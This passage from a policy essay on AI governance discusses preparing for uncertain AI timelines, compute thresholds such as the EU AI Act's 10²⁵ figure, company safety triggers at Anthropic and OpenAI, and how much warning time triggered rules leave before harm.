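The result assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo also model only one company and no foreign rival. A country that expects a rival to ignore the limit may refuse to set it.

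### Preparing for a wide range of dates

Some writers want governments to prepare now and postpone the most intrusive decisions. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, assume a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, great uncertainty about how to govern it, and long lead times for building institutions. They recommend that governments:

- collect information from AI companies;
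- protect whistleblowers;
- build the capacity to test models before release;
- write legal definitions that officials can update without a new law.

They say that these measures would put a negligible burden on companies and that taxpayers would pay most of the cost. This is plausible for hiring experts, but less so for compulsory pre-release tests, which could delay a product. They also write that if governments take the forecasts seriously, virtually anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. That reasoning would justify the heavy regulation they want to avoid. A better argument for their plan is that it shortens the lead time, so a government can wait longer before deciding on strict rules.

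Toby Ord reaches similar advice from the forecasts themselves. In his essay for Forethought, he gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will transform the world between 3 and 100 years from now. He points out that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for early dates, also gives a wide range. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will first match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term at 28 per cent, during the next at 35 per cent, during the one after at 13 per cent, and later still at 24 per cent. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a one in three chance of planning for the right one.

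Ord warns ministers not to use the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date is convenient. He compares doing so to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns them not to wait until the date is clear, because by then only crude emergency measures will be left. He wants governments to give early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it.

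His advice doesn't cover how to divide a limited budget between early and late dates. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note whose authors call it rough, examines that question for people who want to reduce the risks from AI. It compares cases in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. The usual argument for concentrating on the earliest date is that fewer people are ready for it and the risk of AI takeover is higher.

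The note offers two main counterarguments. The first is that money, staff and knowledge can grow in the meantime. At 10 to 25 per cent a year, the range the note gives for the past growth of the effective altruism movement, they would be 2.4 to 7.5 times larger after nine years. The second is its estimate that, if people keep control of AI, the future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came by 2035 than by 2027, mainly because a sudden early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. Reducing the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the later case would then do as much good as reducing it by up to 1.5 points in the early one.

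These percentages are guesses about the value of the entire future, and a small change in them could reverse the ranking. The note's practical advice is more useful. It recommends that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately concentrate on early dates, and funders on somewhat later ones, because spending large sums well takes time. A government employs both kinds of people, so its cybersecurity staff could prepare for next year while its research councils fund work that matures in the 2030s.

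### Rules that wait for an event

A trigger lets a government or company decide in advance what to do without deciding when. Sarma and colleagues would use test results to trigger security measures, and would use job losses, wages and productivity to trigger labour policy. Support for research would continue regardless of the forecasts.

AI policy already has several kinds of trigger:

- **Company frameworks** commit a developer to stricter safeguards when its model reaches a stated level of ability.
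- **Compute thresholds** apply legal duties to models that take more than a stated amount of computing power to train.
- **Review clauses** require officials to reconsider a law at fixed intervals.
- **Staged legislation** begins with disclosure and adds stricter rules as evidence of danger accumulates. Amodei's move from transparency laws to compulsory tests follows this pattern.

A review clause sets a date, so it works best when the law is likely to become outdated at a predictable rate. Starting in 2027, California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. Amodei's stages have a related weakness, because he didn't say in advance what evidence would move him from one stage to the next. A legislator who agreed with him in 2024 could still dispute in 2026 whether it was time for the next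 stage.

### The record of compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's risks, among other duties. California law and Biden's revoked executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶.

Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor measure of danger but defend it as a threshold for process rules. If that threshold is misplaced, some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. They think a threshold for banning a model would need far more care, including a comparison of costs and benefits.

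The number of models above the EU's threshold grew quickly. In December 2023, the European Commission said the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. That spring, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the American one.

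Their forecast can't be scored until then, but the early count gives a rough check. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the first 30 or so models took a little over two years. If developers kept adding them at that rate, there would be nearly 80 by the end of 2028, which is below the forecast range. The forecast is right only if the rate increases, as Kumar and Manning expect. The counts are also uncertain because many developers don't disclose how much computing power they used, so outsiders have to estimate it.

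As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for training computing power can start to cover ordinary models that pose little danger. It can also miss dangerous models as more efficient training reduces the computing power they need. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which regulators could manage, but a model dangerous enough to regulate in 2025 would drop out of the rules by 2028, when more people could afford to build one like it. The EU chose a fixed threshold that the Commission can change, and lets the Commission designate models below it. Designation makes the trigger more accurate, but someone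 has to notice the model first.

### What companies did when their triggers fired

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked much as intended in May 2025. The company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. It could apply them at once because it had prepared them beforehand.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's most demanding promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one company may only hand the lead to a less careful one, but this was already true when it made the promise in 2023.

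This is close to the problem Koh and Sanguanmoo call time-inconsistency. The promise demanded little of the company while the trigger was distant, but the company had more reason to abandon it as its models improved and competition intensified. A law would be harder to abandon, since a company can't repeal it alone and its domestic rivals, though not its foreign ones, would have to stop too.

OpenAI faced its own highest threshold six months later. Its Preparedness Framework, as published in April 2025, called for development to halt at the "Critical" level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. These were the main steps:

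| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cyber ability, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stronger controls |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Started the largest run |
| 1 September | Named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level |
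| 3 September | Began releasing it, with the full cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers |

OpenAI delayed valuable work and kept the most dangerous abilities from most customers, apparently because of the threshold and the break-in at Hugging Face. Yet only 27 days passed between its first warning and the release. OpenAI had written the threshold, judged whether the model met it, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company would also change the rules. An outside regulator might have made the same decision, but the public would have had more reason to trust it.

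### Why milestones have rarely changed policy

The RAND team warns against using indicators to trigger automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay difficult for years, and gained users very quickly, but Sarma and colleagues observe that policy "did not change dramatically in response to any single capability milestone". They think this is partly because people struggle to define thresholds in advance, disagree about their importance when a model crosses them, and need to know the circumstances before choosing a response.

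They suggest that planners reconsider long timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 per cent of AI research. Anthropic put the share of work that Claude led at 26 per cent in August 2026, but a model could lead a project without automating most of it, or automate most of the work while a person led. Two officials could therefore look at the same company and disagree about whether the threshold had been met.

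However, the past milestones are limited evidence against legal triggers, because no law had attached a consequence to them and nobody had promised to act when, for example, an AI system passed the bar exam. When a statute sets a numerical threshold and a duty, as the EU's does, a company that crosses the threshold has to respond or break the law. The main lesson from RAND's examples is that a milestone probably won't prompt a response unless one has been prepared. For uncertain measures, such as the share of research that AI automates, a trigger could require a review by a fixed date instead of imposing an automatic ban.

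### Why a trigger still needs lead time

A trigger removes the arrival date from the calculation. If a rule applies as soon as a model shows a certain ability, legislators don't need to know whether that will happen in 2028 or 2038. The test for being in time becomes:

> warning time > lead time remaining when the trigger fires

Warning time is the period between the trigger and the harm. This example uses invented figures, except for the 18 months, which come from the SAFE AI Act.

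| Work finished before the trigger | Lead time remaining | In time with 8 months' warning? | In time with 24 months' warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | No | No |
| Law passed | 18 months | No | Yes |
| Law passed, inspectors hired and tests ready | 2 months | Yes | Yes |

Legislators can lengthen the warning by setting the trigger at a lower level of ability, but they have to forecast the pace of progress to know how much lower. Suppose a system becomes dangerous when it can complete month-long tasks, and the trigger is a week-long task, about two doublings earlier. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the warning lasts about eight months. If AI research speeds up and the horizon doubles every two months, the warning lasts about four.

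If task length doubles every four months, legislators who want 18 months of warning would have to set the trigger four and a half doublings below the danger level, at tasks of about seven and a half hours. By METR's measurements, AI systems had passed that length by March 2026, so a trigger adopted in December 2026 would already have been met.

Amodei's stages had the same problem in practice. When he concluded from Claude Mythos Preview that tests should be binding, Congress had passed no law to require them. If Congress had passed one in 2024 that took effect only when a model showed such abilities, officials could have used the time before then to hire testers and agree on methods. Instead, almost all of the lead time still lay ahead when the evidence appeared.
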